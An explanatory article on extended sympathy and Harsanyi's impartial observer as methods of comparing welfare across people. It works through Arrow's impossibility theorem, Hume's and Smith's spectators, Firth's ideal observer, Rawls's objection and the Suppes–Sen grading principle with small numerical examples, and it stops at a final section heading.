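# Extended sympathy and the impartial observer as ways of comparing people's welfare

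## Why comparing people's welfare is hard, and the two devices

Extended sympathy and the impartial observer are two methods for comparing how well off different people are. Both belong to welfare economics, which ranks policies and institutions by how people fare under them. In both, someone imagines being each of several people in turn, with that person's circumstances and tastes, and judges whose position would be better. The American economist Kenneth Arrow used such judgements to ask whether a society can choose fairly among policies. John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-born economist, added probabilities to the exercise and used it to argue for utilitarianism, the view that the best arrangement has the greatest sum (or average) of welfare.

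People often compare one another's welfare in daily life. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend to give it to. He would surely consider who would enjoy it most. Voters and officials face a similar question when they decide who should get public help. But people have direct access only to their own feelings and preferences, and many economists took this to mean that comparing one person's satisfaction with another's makes no sense.

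Much of economics is unaffected by that conclusion. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives as examples the derivation of demand curves and the analysis of Pareto optimality (a situation is Pareto optimal when nobody can gain unless somebody else loses). But the conclusion does matter for questions about equality and distribution. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), takes the case of a tax on a single commodity. On the usual assumptions, abolishing the tax and redistributing income suitably could make everybody better off. Many different redistributions would do this, however, and they favour different groups. Society needs a principle beyond the Pareto test to choose among them.

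### Two people, two states

A social state is a full description of how things are for everyone. Arrow's version includes each person's goods and labour, municipal services, diplomacy and "the erection of statues to famous men". Suppose there are only two people, Ana and Ben, and two social states, x and y. A person's welfare is how well their life goes for them. Suppose for now that a common scale measures it.

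| | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Sum | Worst-off position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State x | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| State y | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

A move from x to y lowers Ana's welfare by 4 and raises Ben's by 5. Someone who adds up welfare will favour y, while someone who judges by the worst-off position will favour x.

These two verdicts draw on different facts. To reach the first, one has to know that Ben's gain is larger than Ana's loss, which is a comparison of units. It makes no difference how well off either of them was to begin with: if Ana had 100 more in both states, the sums would be 108 and 109, and y would still win. The second verdict depends on who is worse off than whom, which is a comparison of levels. Harsanyi makes the same point about moral theories. Utilitarianism needs comparable units and can do without comparable levels. The reverse holds for the maximin principle in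 John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which assesses a society by its worst-off members, at least when one reads the principle in terms of utility. (Rawls later identified the worst off by their share of "primary goods" instead.)

### What a person's own preferences fix

Without the common scale, we have only Ana's and Ben's preferences to go on. Economists describe preferences with utility numbers, and how much information the numbers contain depends on how one obtains them.

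Ordinal utility represents only the order of a person's preferences. If Ana prefers x to y, we can assign them utilities of 4 and 0, but 1,000 and −3 would work equally well. The numbers don't measure how strongly she prefers x. Most branches of economic theory need only ordinal utility.

Cardinal utility also gives meaning to differences. The usual route to it runs through choices under risk, and goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published their theorem in 1947. Call any option that yields various outcomes with known probabilities a lottery. Suppose a person's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions:

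- **Completeness:** she can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** if she prefers L to M and M to N, she prefers L to N.
- **Continuity:** if M lies between L and N in her ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to her as M.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of them she prefers.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) theorem is that numbers u then exist for the outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery L that gives outcomes A₁, …, Aₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the expected utility is

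EU(L) = p₁u(A₁) + p₂u(A₂) + … + pₙu(Aₙ).

One can construct the numbers directly by assigning 0 to her worst outcome and 1 to her best. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which she is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a lottery with chance p of the best and 1 − p of the worst.

Harsanyi explains what differences between vNM utilities mean in terms of choice. The step from A to A′ is worth more to someone than the step from B to B′ exactly when that person prefers an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A, because u(A′) − u(A) > u(B′) − u(B) rearranges to ½u(A′) + ½u(B) > ½u(B′) + ½u(A). So if Ana is indifferent between a third state z for certain and a coin toss between x and y, then z lies halfway between x and y on her utility scale. It is a further claim that z also lies halfway between them in welfare. Arrow and Rawls both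 objected that vNM numbers express attitudes to gambling, which they thought had no bearing on ethics.

Even if vNM numbers track something important, preferences don't determine the zero or unit of anyone's scale. If u represents Ana's preferences between lotteries, so does a + bu, for any number a and any positive number b. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise describe the same temperatures with different zeros and degrees. This freedom to choose the zero and unit is harmless for one person, but it invalidates both verdicts when we compare two people.

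Suppose Ana's and Ben's vNM numbers are the figures in the table. If we halve Ben's, so that he has 2 in x and 4.5 in y, he would still make the same choices between states and between lotteries. But the sum is now 6 in x and 4.5 in y, so it favours x instead of y. If we instead keep Ben's original numbers and add 10 to Ana's, hers become 14 in x and 10 in y, and she too would make the same choices as before. But the lowest number is now 4 in x and 9 in y, both Ben's, so the worst-off rule favours y instead of x. All that stays the same under these changes is that Ana prefers x and Ben prefers y.

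Giving everyone 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best creates a common scale, but it assumes that the best outcome is equally good for everybody and the worst equally bad. Nothing in their preferences supports that. If x and y are the only outcomes, Ana gets 1 from x and 0 from y, Ben gets 0 from x and 1 from y, and the sums tie. But by the original figures, Ben gains 5 in moving from x to y and Ana loses only 4, and the rescaling erases that difference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman raises a related objection where the information is only ordinal. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, reports his argument that Jill's being higher in her ranking than Ira is in his doesn't show that she is better off. A ranking has no units of distance, so their "locations" in the two rankings can't be compared.

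### Arrow's impossibility theorem

Arrow considered rules that use everyone's rankings of the social states, and nothing else, to produce one ranking for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the now standard form of his theorem, which places five conditions on such a rule. The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings. It must always return a ranking, which may contain ties but not cycles. If everyone strictly prefers one state to another, society must too. Nobody may be a dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become society's. Society's ranking of two states may depend only on how people rank those two, which Arrow called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. With at least two people and at least three states, no rule satisfies all five conditions.

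Arrow's proof for two people is short and uses three states, a, b and c. Suppose that Ana prefers a to b, Ben prefers b to a, and society ranks a above b. By independence, it must do so whenever they disagree in this way. If Ana ranks the states a, b, c and Ben ranks them b, c, a, society ranks a above b, and it ranks b above c because both of them do. It must therefore rank a above c, although Ben prefers c to a. Further steps of the same sort give Ana her way on every pair, which makes her a dictator. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so if neither is to be a dictator, every disagreement between them must end in a tie. Now suppose Ana ranks the states a, b, c and Ben ranks them c, a, b. Both prefer a to b, so society ranks a above b. They disagree about b and c, so those two tie, and society must rank a above c. But they also disagree about a and c, so a and c must tie, which is a contradiction.

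Declaring a tie whenever two people disagree is strange if one of them has far more at stake, but rankings don't show how much anyone has at stake. Arrow restated his theorem to make this premise explicit. If interpersonal comparisons of utility are excluded, every satisfactory way of deriving social preferences from a wide range of individual tastes is either dictatorial or imposed, meaning that it settles some choices regardless of what people want. At the time he accepted the exclusion because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. Kotaro Suzumura, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Extended Sympathy Type and the Possibility of Social Choice* (1996), traces the exclusion to the belief that such comparisons had no basis in observable choice.

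The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a case in which Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and a reform would take a little from Peter for Paul's benefit. In a second case, Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and the reform would take from Peter to enrich Paul further. Paul favours the reform both times and Peter opposes it both times, so a rule based only on the pattern of preferences has to treat the two reforms alike, which is hard to accept. Arrow's independence condition does not by itself forbid a rule that treats them differently because of Peter's and Paul's incomes. But incomes are evidence about welfare only if one can say what a given income does for people with different needs and tastes, which again requires a comparison between persons.

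The economist Amartya Sen proved that an impossibility remains even when the rule can use each person's cardinal utilities, if it cannot compare them across people. As halving Ben's numbers showed, the size of his preference cannot be compared with the size of Ana's until the two scales share a unit. In a survey of social choice with comparable well-being, Blackorby and Bossert argue that adding information that makes well-being comparable across people is the most promising escape from Arrow's result.

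### Ranking positions, and ranking lotteries over positions

Extended sympathy and the impartial observer are two ways to get that information. The pair (x, i) means the position of being person i in social state x, with i's circumstances and tastes. With two people, Ana and Ben, and two social states, there are four positions. Harsanyi, who uses "position" for the circumstances alone, represents the same idea by a function V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ), where Aᵢ is the resources available to i and Rᵢ is the traits of character and upbringing that explain i's tastes.

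In the first device, an observer ranks the positions. An extended sympathy judgement is a judgement that being i in state x is better than, worse than or as good as being j in state y. Arrow (1978), in *Extended Sympathy and the Possibility of Social Choice*, examines what such judgements would do for his original problem. An observer who sees the table's figures correctly will put (y, Ben) first, (x, Ana) and (x, Ben) level in the middle, and (y, Ana) last. The worst-off rule needs only this ranking, and it picks x because the lowest position in x outranks the lowest in y. The ranking does not settle which state has the larger sum. If Ben's welfare in y were 5 instead of 9, the ranking would be the same, but the total in y would fall from 9 to 5, below the total of 8 in x.

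An ordinalist, who gives no meaning to differences in utility even within one life, can consistently compare people's levels of welfare without comparing their gains. Harsanyi shows that a cardinalist, who does give meaning to those differences, must accept comparisons of gains too. Suppose Ana in situation A is as well off as Ben in B, and Ana in a better situation A′ is as well off as Ben in B′. Then Ana's gain from A to A′ equals Ben's gain from B to B′. Each of them can measure their other gains against this one. Every gain of Ana's can therefore be compared with every gain of Ben's, just as two matching temperatures are enough to convert Celsius into Fahrenheit.

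Harsanyi's device asks the observer to rank lotteries over positions as well as the positions themselves. In his 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he began by conceding that the older view of social welfare, as a sum of utilities that people measure and compare by intuition, had not survived the Pareto school's criticism. Lotteries gave him a firmer basis. The impartial observer ranks social states as if equally likely to turn out to be any member of society, so state x becomes an even chance of (x, Ana) or (x, Ben), and y an even chance of (y, Ana) or (y, Ben). If the observer's preferences between such lotteries meet the vNM conditions, a single utility scale, with one zero and one unit, covers all four positions. If the numbers on that scale match the table, x is worth 4 and y is worth 4.5, so the observer prefers y, the state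 with the larger sum. Harsanyi derives average utilitarianism from this device.

The observer's utilities need not match the welfare levels in the table, however. An observer who is wary of gambles might give (y, Ben) a utility of 7 while keeping 4 for both positions in x and 0 for (y, Ana). The lottery for y would then have an expected utility of 3.5, compared with 4 for x, so this observer would choose x even though Ben's welfare in y is still 9.

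## Impartial spectators and ideal observers before welfare economics

Moral philosophers imagined an outside observer about two centuries before Harsanyi added a lottery to the idea. David Hume and Adam Smith used such an observer to explain how people come to approve of some characters and actions and condemn others. Neither was trying to rank social states by people's welfare.

### Hume's general point of view

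Hume, in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), uses "sympathy" for the process by which one person comes to share another's feeling. He compares people to strings at the same tension, which all move when one does. We can't perceive another person's passion directly, so we infer it from its causes or effects, and our idea of it becomes so lively that we begin to feel it ourselves. Hume writes that at an operation, just seeing the assistants lay out the bandages and heat the irons would fill him with pity and terror. The process works because human minds are alike, so any feeling one person has, others can also have to some degree.

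Hume uses sympathy to explain why we approve of qualities that bring us no benefit. He imagines meeting a stranger who has skilfully got himself out of serious business difficulties, and feeling immediate esteem for him. Since Hume has no stake in the stranger's happiness, he concludes that only sympathy can make it matter to him.

Sympathy fades with distance, but approval doesn't seem to. We feel more for acquaintances than for strangers, yet "a judicious spectator" esteems the same good quality equally in China and in England. Hume replies that we correct for our position. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but we don't conclude that it is less beautiful. A diligent servant may stir more affection in his master than Marcus Brutus does, but the master doesn't call the servant's character more praiseworthy, because he knows he would feel more for Brutus if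 he stood as near to him. Without such corrections, people in different positions would constantly contradict one another and could hardly discuss anyone's character.

From Hume's common point of view, we consider the pleasure and interest of the person being judged and of people connected with that person, a smaller group than the whole of society. Hume also judges a character by the effects it naturally tends to have, whether or not they occur. A generous man in a dungeon can help nobody but keeps our esteem, because "virtue in rags is still virtue". Two social states could therefore differ greatly in welfare while the characters in them deserved the same approval. Approval also does not commit anyone to act. For example, a badly planned house may displease Hume on its owner's behalf, even though he would refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it.

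### Smith's impartial spectator

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith traces fellow-feeling to "changing places in fancy with the sufferer", which gives the onlooker a feeling weaker than the sufferer's but not altogether unlike it. He addresses how much of himself the onlooker leaves behind when he denies that sympathy is a disguised form of self-love. A man who condoles with a friend on the death of an only son considers what he would suffer if he really were the friend, not what he would suffer if he, with his own character and profession, had a son who died. "I not only change circumstances with you, but I change persons and characters," Smith writes. Fontaine (2023), in *Smith at 300*, wonders whether Smith meant this literally or was exaggerating to correct the opposite error.

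Another of Smith's examples casts some doubt on the literal reading. A man who has lost his reason laughs and sings, unaware that anything is wrong, and onlookers pity him. They can't be sharing his feelings, since he is cheerful. Smith says they imagine being in his condition while somehow keeping their present judgement. If they had changed characters with him completely, they would feel cheerful too. Smith's spectator evidently need not evaluate each position by the tastes of the person in it, as Harsanyi's observer must.

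The spectator's main job is to approve or disapprove. He imagines himself in someone's situation and compares what he would feel with what the person actually feels. If the two agree, he approves of the person's sentiment as proper. If a man rages over a trivial slight, the spectator cannot share his anger and disapproves. Smith applies the same test to our own conduct, which we must view with another man's eyes "and from his station". We approve of what we did if we can share the approval of this "supposed equitable judge". Smith adds that someone who grew up entirely alone could not assess his own character, just as he could not assess the beauty of his own face.

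Suppose that Ben, from the earlier example, has forced through the change from x to y. Smith's spectator would consider Ben's motives and whether Ana's resentment is in proportion to her injury, but would not weigh Ben's gain of 5 against Ana's loss of 4. Kandil and Fernandes (1998) draw a similar contrast: Harsanyi's observer calculates the consequences of actions, while Smith's uses analogy to evaluate an actor's motives in a specific situation. Economists who write about sympathy or empathy often claim Smith as a predecessor, but Sugden (2002), in *Beyond sympathy and empathy*, argues that what Smith called fellow-feeling is distinct from both.

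### Firth's ideal observer and Brandt's objection

Hume and Smith were describing how people make moral judgements, whereas the American philosopher Roderick Firth used an imaginary observer to define what moral statements mean. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), he proposed that to call an act right is to claim that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer has six traits. It is omniscient about non-moral facts; the definition would be circular if it also had to know which acts were right. It is omnipercipient, meaning that it can vividly imagine all those facts, including what each affected person goes through. It is disinterested and dispassionate, so it has no stake in the outcome and no jealousy or affection towards particular people. It is also consistent, and otherwise a normal human being.

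The definition mentions no particular speaker or culture, so two people who argue about whether an act is wrong are making incompatible claims about the same thing. Theories that tie moral statements to somebody's state of mind often have trouble explaining how people can genuinely disagree. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory as one that avoids this problem.

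Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, objected in 1955 that ideal observers might disagree. Two observers with no stake in the matter could know and vividly imagine the same facts and still react differently because they had grown up differently. Brandt had done fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona, where children kept small birds as toys and often injured or killed them in rough play. The adults he asked saw little wrong with this, and he could find no difference between their beliefs about the birds' pain and his own. If such a moral disagreement could survive full information, ideal observers would not all share a single reaction.

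Firth published a reply alongside the objection. His theory can be defended in two ways. First, much actual moral disagreement comes from ignorance, bias and weak imagination, and an ideal observer has none of these, so a critic needs to show that some disagreement would remain. Second, even if ideal observers did disagree about an act, the theory would stay consistent. It treats a moral statement as a claim about every ideal observer, so it would be false that the act is right and also false that it is wrong. But the more ideal observers disagree, the more cases there are in which no moral claim is true.

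Ana and Ben's case suggests that this problem could be serious. Two ideal observers might accept every figure in the table and still disagree, one favouring y for its larger sum and the other favouring x because Ana has nothing in y. None of Firth's six traits obviously excludes either observer.

### Rawls on the separateness of persons

Rawls points out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that an ideal observer must also be perfectly sympathetic to arrive at utilitarianism. A perfectly sympathetic spectator imagines being each person in turn and feels each one's satisfactions and frustrations as if they were his own. How strongly he approves of a social state depends on the balance of these feelings. Ana's loss in the move from x to y pains him by 4 and Ben's gain pleases him by 5, so he welcomes the move.

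Rawls objects that this is how one prudent person decides about one life. Someone who has a painful operation now for better health later gets the benefit, whereas Ana suffers a loss and gets nothing in return. By gathering everybody's experiences into a single imagined mind, the spectator treats a trade-off between two people as though it took place within one, and so utilitarianism, in Rawls's words, "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". He suggests a different exercise, in which the spectator expects to split into many people who will lead separate lives. It is then much less clear that one successor's happiness makes up for another's misery.

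R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher and one of utilitarianism's main defenders, answered that the spectator knows people are distinct. Being impartial between people, he thought, simply means giving equal weight to their equal interests. The utilitarian can also point out that rival principles impose losses too. A society that moves from y to x under the worst-off rule takes 5 from Ben to give Ana 4. So Rawls can't be objecting to trade-offs between people as such. His remaining objection is that the spectator gives no independent weight to who bears the losses or how badly off they already are.

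Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), questioned the contrast. He argued that a person's identity over time consists in physical and psychological connections, many of which weaken over the years. If the unity of a single life is less deep than we suppose, the boundaries between lives may matter less too. But the argument can also count against utilitarianism. If a man's connection to his later self is weak, one might doubt that his later happiness compensates him for suffering now. Even trade-offs within one life would then need the kind of justification Rawls asked for.

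The charge does not strictly apply to Harsanyi's version of the device, because his observer never has everyone's experiences. A lottery puts the observer in exactly one position. A Rawlsian can still reply that the chance of being Ben compensates the observer for the risk of being Ana, whereas the actual Ana never had a chance of being Ben.

### Sympathy and empathy

Rawls's spectator understands what each person's life is like and cares about it. In modern terms, he has both empathy and sympathy. Empathy is understanding another's situation from the inside, and sympathy is concern about how the other person fares. Hume and Smith had only the word "sympathy", but the idea of empathy was essential to what they wrote, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics*. A person can have empathy without sympathy, as a swindler does when he understands his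 victim well but doesn't care about him.

Economists have not used "sympathy" and "empathy" consistently. Fontaine (1997), in *Identification and Economic Behavior*, finds two uses of "sympathy". In Sen's, concern for another person directly affects one's own welfare. In Arrow's "extended sympathy", the word refers only to comparing positions. Economists have also used "empathy" both for utility that depends on other people's utility and for imagining oneself in someone else's place, as Harsanyi does. Arrow's term is a little misleading, because judging that (x, i) is better than (y, j) requires no concern for either i or j.

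Empathy also comes in degrees. Fontaine contrasts "If I were in your place" with "If I were you in your place". Suppose Ana lives above a music bar and needs silence to sleep. An observer who loves music and imagines himself only in her circumstances may think her flat is delightful. If he also imagines having her character, he will find it miserable. Fontaine calls imagining both full empathetic identification, and he thinks only this yields real understanding of another person. He grants that it is risky and that the result is at best an approximation.

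Harsanyi needs the complete exchange, in which the observer judges each position by the attitudes and tastes of the person who holds it. He states this requirement in a footnote to his 1955 paper, and *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin 2001) singles out that footnote as essential. The observer doesn't have to be moved by anyone's suffering, because an observer who might turn out to be Ana has a selfish reason to care how Ana fares. This uncertainty takes the place of the concern that Rawls's spectator felt. Sympathy still matters outside the thought experiment, because real people know who they are and need some motive to care what they would have chosen if they hadn't known.

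### What Harsanyi took over and what he added

In his 1977 book, Harsanyi wrote that the moral point of view is essentially that of "a sympathetic but impartial observer", and he referred to Smith. In a 1958 paper he had endorsed a version of Kant's demand that one act only on principles one could want everyone to follow. Mongin regards this mixture of Smith and Kant as typical of a long tradition that bases moral judgement on impartiality, and adds that the Kantian part usually comes from a diluted Kantianism more than from Kant himself.

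In the tradition of Smith's impartial spectator and Firth's ideal observer, impartiality means disregarding whatever is irrelevant to the case, such as one's own stake in it. Harsanyi instead based impartiality on ignorance. In 1953 he described the impartial judge of a social system as someone choosing in "complete ignorance of what his own position" within it would be. Smith's spectator knows that he is a bystander, and Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact. Harsanyi's observer may know everything about each position in society except which one will be his own.

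The economist William Vickrey had published a similar idea in 1945. He imagined someone choosing between economies with different distributions of income, with an equal chance of landing "in the shoes of each member" of the one he chose. Vickrey's chooser keeps his own tastes and does not know only what his income will be. Mongin objects that someone who judges every position by his own preferences is not detached enough from himself to be making a moral judgement. From 1955, Harsanyi's observer did not know what his tastes would be either.

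Not knowing who one will be does not by itself lead to utilitarianism. The parties in Rawls's theory are also ignorant of this, but Rawls has them set probabilities aside and look to the worst position. Harsanyi kept the probabilities and used the von Neumann-Morgenstern theory of choice under risk, which neither Smith nor Kant had. Mongin points out that this theory is why Harsanyi's observer ranks social states by adding up utilities.

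## Extended sympathy and the grading principle

Arrow discussed extended sympathy judgements near the end of the second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1963). These judgements compare person i's position in state x with person j's position in state y. Someone might judge, for example, that a healthy gardener under one tax system is better off than an ill banker under another. A person's position includes their skills and aptitudes as well as their income. Arrow noted that moral writers had used this kind of judgement since ancient times, and that people often rely on it informally when they talk about welfare.

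An ordinary preference is the special case in which i and j are the same person. Ana's preference for x over y compares (x, Ana) with (y, Ana). With two people and two states, there are six pairs of positions to compare. Two of these pairs involve only one person, and the other four compare a position of Ana's with one of Ben's. Arrow's original framework did not include those four comparisons.

In his 1978 paper, Arrow answers the objection that no choice could reveal such a judgement, since nobody can choose to become someone else. He argues that economists already attribute to people preferences between options they don't have. A sick person prefers to be well, and we can test this by offering to sell a treatment if one exists, but the preference would be there even if none did. Arrow likewise treats the ability to enjoy wine as a good alongside the wine itself. One person can't give that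 ability to another, but people can still rank options that include it. Arrow was not entirely comfortable with this reply, because reducing a person to a list of qualities seemed to him to deny something about individuality. He said this feeling had made him slow to accept comparisons between persons.

### Suppes's definition of "more just than"

The American philosopher Patrick Suppes asked what an observer's ranking of all the positions implies about which state is more just. *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles* (Suppes, 1966) developed ideas that he had first circulated in 1957, before Arrow's second edition.

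Suppes uses "grading principle" for any transitive ranking in which no two outcomes are each above the other, even if it leaves some pairs unranked. He thinks moral principles should grade outcomes rather than apply directly to acts. He imagines coming home to find ink on the rug, which either his four-year-old daughter or the cat has spilt. He can't use "Punish the guilty and defend the innocent" to decide directly whether to punish her, because he doesn't know who did it. But he can use it to judge that punishing her is better than not punishing her if she spilt the ink, and worse if the cat did. He can then weigh these outcomes by their probabilities.

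The Pareto principle is also a grading principle in this sense. It puts x above y if x is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Suppes remarks that an administrator who violated it "would be stoned out of office". But it says nothing when people disagree, so Suppes added a second way for one state to beat another. For two people, Ana and Ben, state x is more just than state y if at least one of the following holds:

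- (x, Ana) is at least as good as (y, Ana), and (x, Ben) is at least as good as (y, Ben), with at least one of them strictly better.
- (x, Ana) is at least as good as (y, Ben), and (x, Ben) is at least as good as (y, Ana), with at least one of them strictly better.

The first condition compares each person with himself or herself, and the second compares each with the other. More generally, for any number of people, x is more just than y if we can match the positions in x one to one with those in y so that each position in x is at least as good as its match and at least one is better. Economists now call this the Suppes–Sen grading principle.

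Take two new states, s and t:

| | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| State s | 3 | 8 |
| State t | 7 | 1 |

Ana prefers t and Ben prefers s, so the Pareto principle does not rank the two states. But Ben in s is better off than Ana in t, and Ana in s is better off than Ben in t, so s is more just by the second condition. The reasoning is that it shouldn't matter who has which position. Swapping Ana's and Ben's positions in t would give a state just as good as t, with Ana at 1 and Ben at 7, and both are better off in s than in that state.

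Only the order of the numbers in the table matters. The observer needs to know that (s, Ben) is best, followed by (t, Ana), (s, Ana) and (t, Ben), but does not need to compare gains with losses.

One can apply the principle quickly by listing each state's positions from worst to best and comparing the lists line by line. The list for s is 3, 8 and the list for t is 1, 7, so s is better on both lines. Comparing lists also shows why the principle can never rank states in a circle. If the list for s matches or beats the list for t on every line, and the list for t does the same against that of some other state, then the list for s must also match or beat that state's list on every line. Suppes proved the same result for two people by going through the possible cases.

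### Pork and beef

The result depends on how the observer ranks the positions. Suppes wanted the observer to treat both people equally by imagining that they exchanged places. But he specified that this meant taking the other person's place in the situation without taking on that person's attributes. The observer therefore judges the other person's position by his own tastes.

In his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, Amartya Sen showed what can go wrong, using an example that Mongin recounts. There are two dishes, one of pork and one of beef, for a devout Muslim and a devout Hindu. In the first arrangement, the Muslim gets the beef and the Hindu gets the pork, so both can eat. In the second, the dishes are swapped, and each faces a meal that his religion forbids. Both prefer the first arrangement.

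If the observer has no religious objection to either food and simply likes pork better, then for him each arrangement contains one position with pork and one with beef. The two lists are identical, so neither arrangement is more just, even though the two people who will eat the food agree about which arrangement is better.

The observer's tastes can even reverse the ranking. If the Muslim also gets a dessert with his pork in the second arrangement, the observer sees pork, beef and a dessert there and only pork and beef in the first, so he must conclude that the second is more just. But the Muslim still can't eat the pork, and a dessert doesn't make up for that. Both people therefore still prefer the first arrangement, and the grading principle contradicts the Pareto principle.

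Suppes's observer is like the music lover who imagines himself in Ana's flat but keeps his own character. Mongin notes that Sen's example can also be read as involving the complete exchange that Harsanyi requires. The observer would then have to compare eating pork as a believing Muslim with eating beef as a believing Hindu. This judgement is much harder, but it concerns what is actually at stake for these two people.

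### The acceptance principle

Later writers added the acceptance principle to make sure that the observer judges other people's positions by their own tastes. It requires the observer to rank (x, j) above (y, j) exactly when person j prefers x to y. Other names for it include "consumer's sovereignty" and "consideration of others".

In Sen's example, the observer must now rank the Muslim's position in the first arrangement above his position in the second, and likewise for the Hindu. Matching each person with himself shows that the first arrangement is more just, even with the dessert added. The observer does not need to decide which of the two would suffer more from breaking his religious law.

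The same argument works for any number of people. If nobody prefers y and somebody prefers x, an observer who follows the acceptance principle must find every person's position in x at least as good as that person's position in y, and at least one better. Matching each person's position in x with their own position in y therefore makes x more just. Since the grading principle never ranks two states both ways, no other matching can make y more just than x. The grading principle therefore includes every Pareto ranking, and it can also rank states where people disagree, as it did with s and t.

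Harsanyi defended the acceptance principle as a basic criterion of personal welfare. To assess how good a situation is for someone, he argued, we should start from that person's own preferences. This prevents an observer from imposing his tastes on others and claiming to know what is good for them. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* notes that economists commonly suppose that someone who prefers x is better off in x. But Mongin emphasises that we stipulate the link between j's preference and the observer's, and that logic alone does not require it.

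The acceptance principle causes problems when people want things for bad reasons. Someone may prefer a useless medicine because he wrongly believes it will cure him, and the observer must then rank the position with the medicine higher. Malicious preferences cause a different problem. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben both have 4 in x, while in y Ana has 0 and Ben has 9. If Ben's whole gain of 5 is pleasure at Ana's ruin, then without it he would have 4 in both states, and x would be more just than y. But the acceptance principle requires the observer to count the pleasure, so the grading principle no longer ranks x above y.

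Harsanyi qualified the principle. In other work from 1977, he distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He held that only true preferences should count, and he also excluded preferences that stem from sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

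The first qualification deals with the useless medicine, but it could bring back Sen's problem. An observer who thinks both dietary laws rest on religious error might claim that neither person would object to either food if fully informed. The observer would then again judge the two arrangements equally good, against the wishes of both people. Whether the qualification helps therefore depends on who decides what counts as an error. Excluding malice, by contrast, is a moral decision that some gains in welfare should not count. Ben may really be happier because Ana is ruined, so leaving out his pleasure does not correct a mistake about his welfare.

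Suppes accepted that critics could object to basing justice on individual rankings. He wrote that his theory's intuitive appeal depends on those rankings already meeting certain criteria of justice, and he had no interesting formal criteria to offer.

### How many pairs of states the principle ranks

The grading principle does not rank Ana and Ben's original states. State y has the worst position, Ana's, so it can't be more just than x, but it also has the best position, Ben's, so x can't be more just than y. Changing the size of the gain or loss makes little difference. The principle would still not rank the states if Ana had 3.9 in y and Ben had 1,000. When everyone is equally well off in one of the two states, as in x, the grading principle ranks them only if the Pareto principle does, because swapping equal positions changes nothing.

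Suppes gives an example with the same structure. An arbitrator who knows two people's needs and wants must choose a trip for each. The first person could go to Hawaii or New York, and the second to Florida or Chicago. The arbitrator easily ranks the four trips, from best to worst, as Hawaii, Florida, New York and Chicago. But he finds it very hard to say whether sending the first person to Hawaii and the second to Chicago is fairer than sending them to New York and Florida. The first option has the best and worst trips, and the other has the two in between. Suppes used this case to explain why a ranking of positions is useful even though it doesn't settle everything. People may find positions easy to rank even when whole outcomes are hard to rank.

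We can estimate how often the principle gives an answer by assuming that there are n people, that no two positions are equally good, and that every order of the 2n positions is equally likely. State x is more just than state y if, at every point going down the observer's ranking from best to worst, at least as many positions from x as from y have appeared. By a standard result in combinatorics, this happens in 1/(n + 1) of the possible orders. The same is true for y, so the principle ranks the two states with probability 2/(n + 1). With two people the probability is two thirds, compared with one half for the Pareto principle. With ten people it is about 18%, compared with about 0.2%. With a thousand people the grading principle ranks only about one pair in 500. Real states are not random, and one that is much more prosperous at every level could easily be more just than another by this test.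 But a policy that helps some people a great deal and leaves others at the bottom of the ranking usually won't produce such a state.

Suppes also tried to use the principle as a guide to action, with the prisoner's dilemma as his example. The police hold two suspects in separate cells. If neither confesses, both get a minor conviction for vagrancy. If both confess, both get a reduced sentence for the serious crime. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets the maximum sentence. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so two self-interested prisoners both confess.

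The grading principle ranks two vagrancy convictions above two reduced sentences. It can't rank the outcome in which one prisoner goes free and the other gets the maximum sentence against either. Suppes therefore proposed that a player should choose an act that can't lead to an outcome less just than another possible outcome, whatever the other player does. Staying silent meets this test and confessing fails it, so both prisoners should stay silent. But a prisoner who follows this advice gets the maximum sentence if his partner confesses. Suppes found it hard to decide whether this counted against his theory or only showed that a fair person can end up worse off than an unfair one.

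He also constructed a game in which his rule leads to an outcome that gives one player the best of seven possible positions and the other player the worst. Ordinary self-interest leads to the third and fourth best, which he thought fairer. The rule allows the more unequal outcome because the grading principle can't rank the two. Suppes concluded that his theory gave satisfactory solutions to only a "perhaps small" subset of such games.

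The grading principle's rankings are hard to reject if one accepts the comparisons of positions behind them and thinks it shouldn't matter who occupies which position. If x beats y under the principle, x has the larger sum of welfare on any common scale. It also wins under leximin, which compares the worst-off positions, then the second worst-off if those tie, and so on. Someone who chooses y for Ana and Ben because of its larger sum and someone who chooses x because of its better worst-off position can therefore both accept the grading principle. To settle their disagreement, they would need a further principle about how to weigh Ana's loss against Ben's gain.

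## Whether one can prefer to be someone else with other tastes

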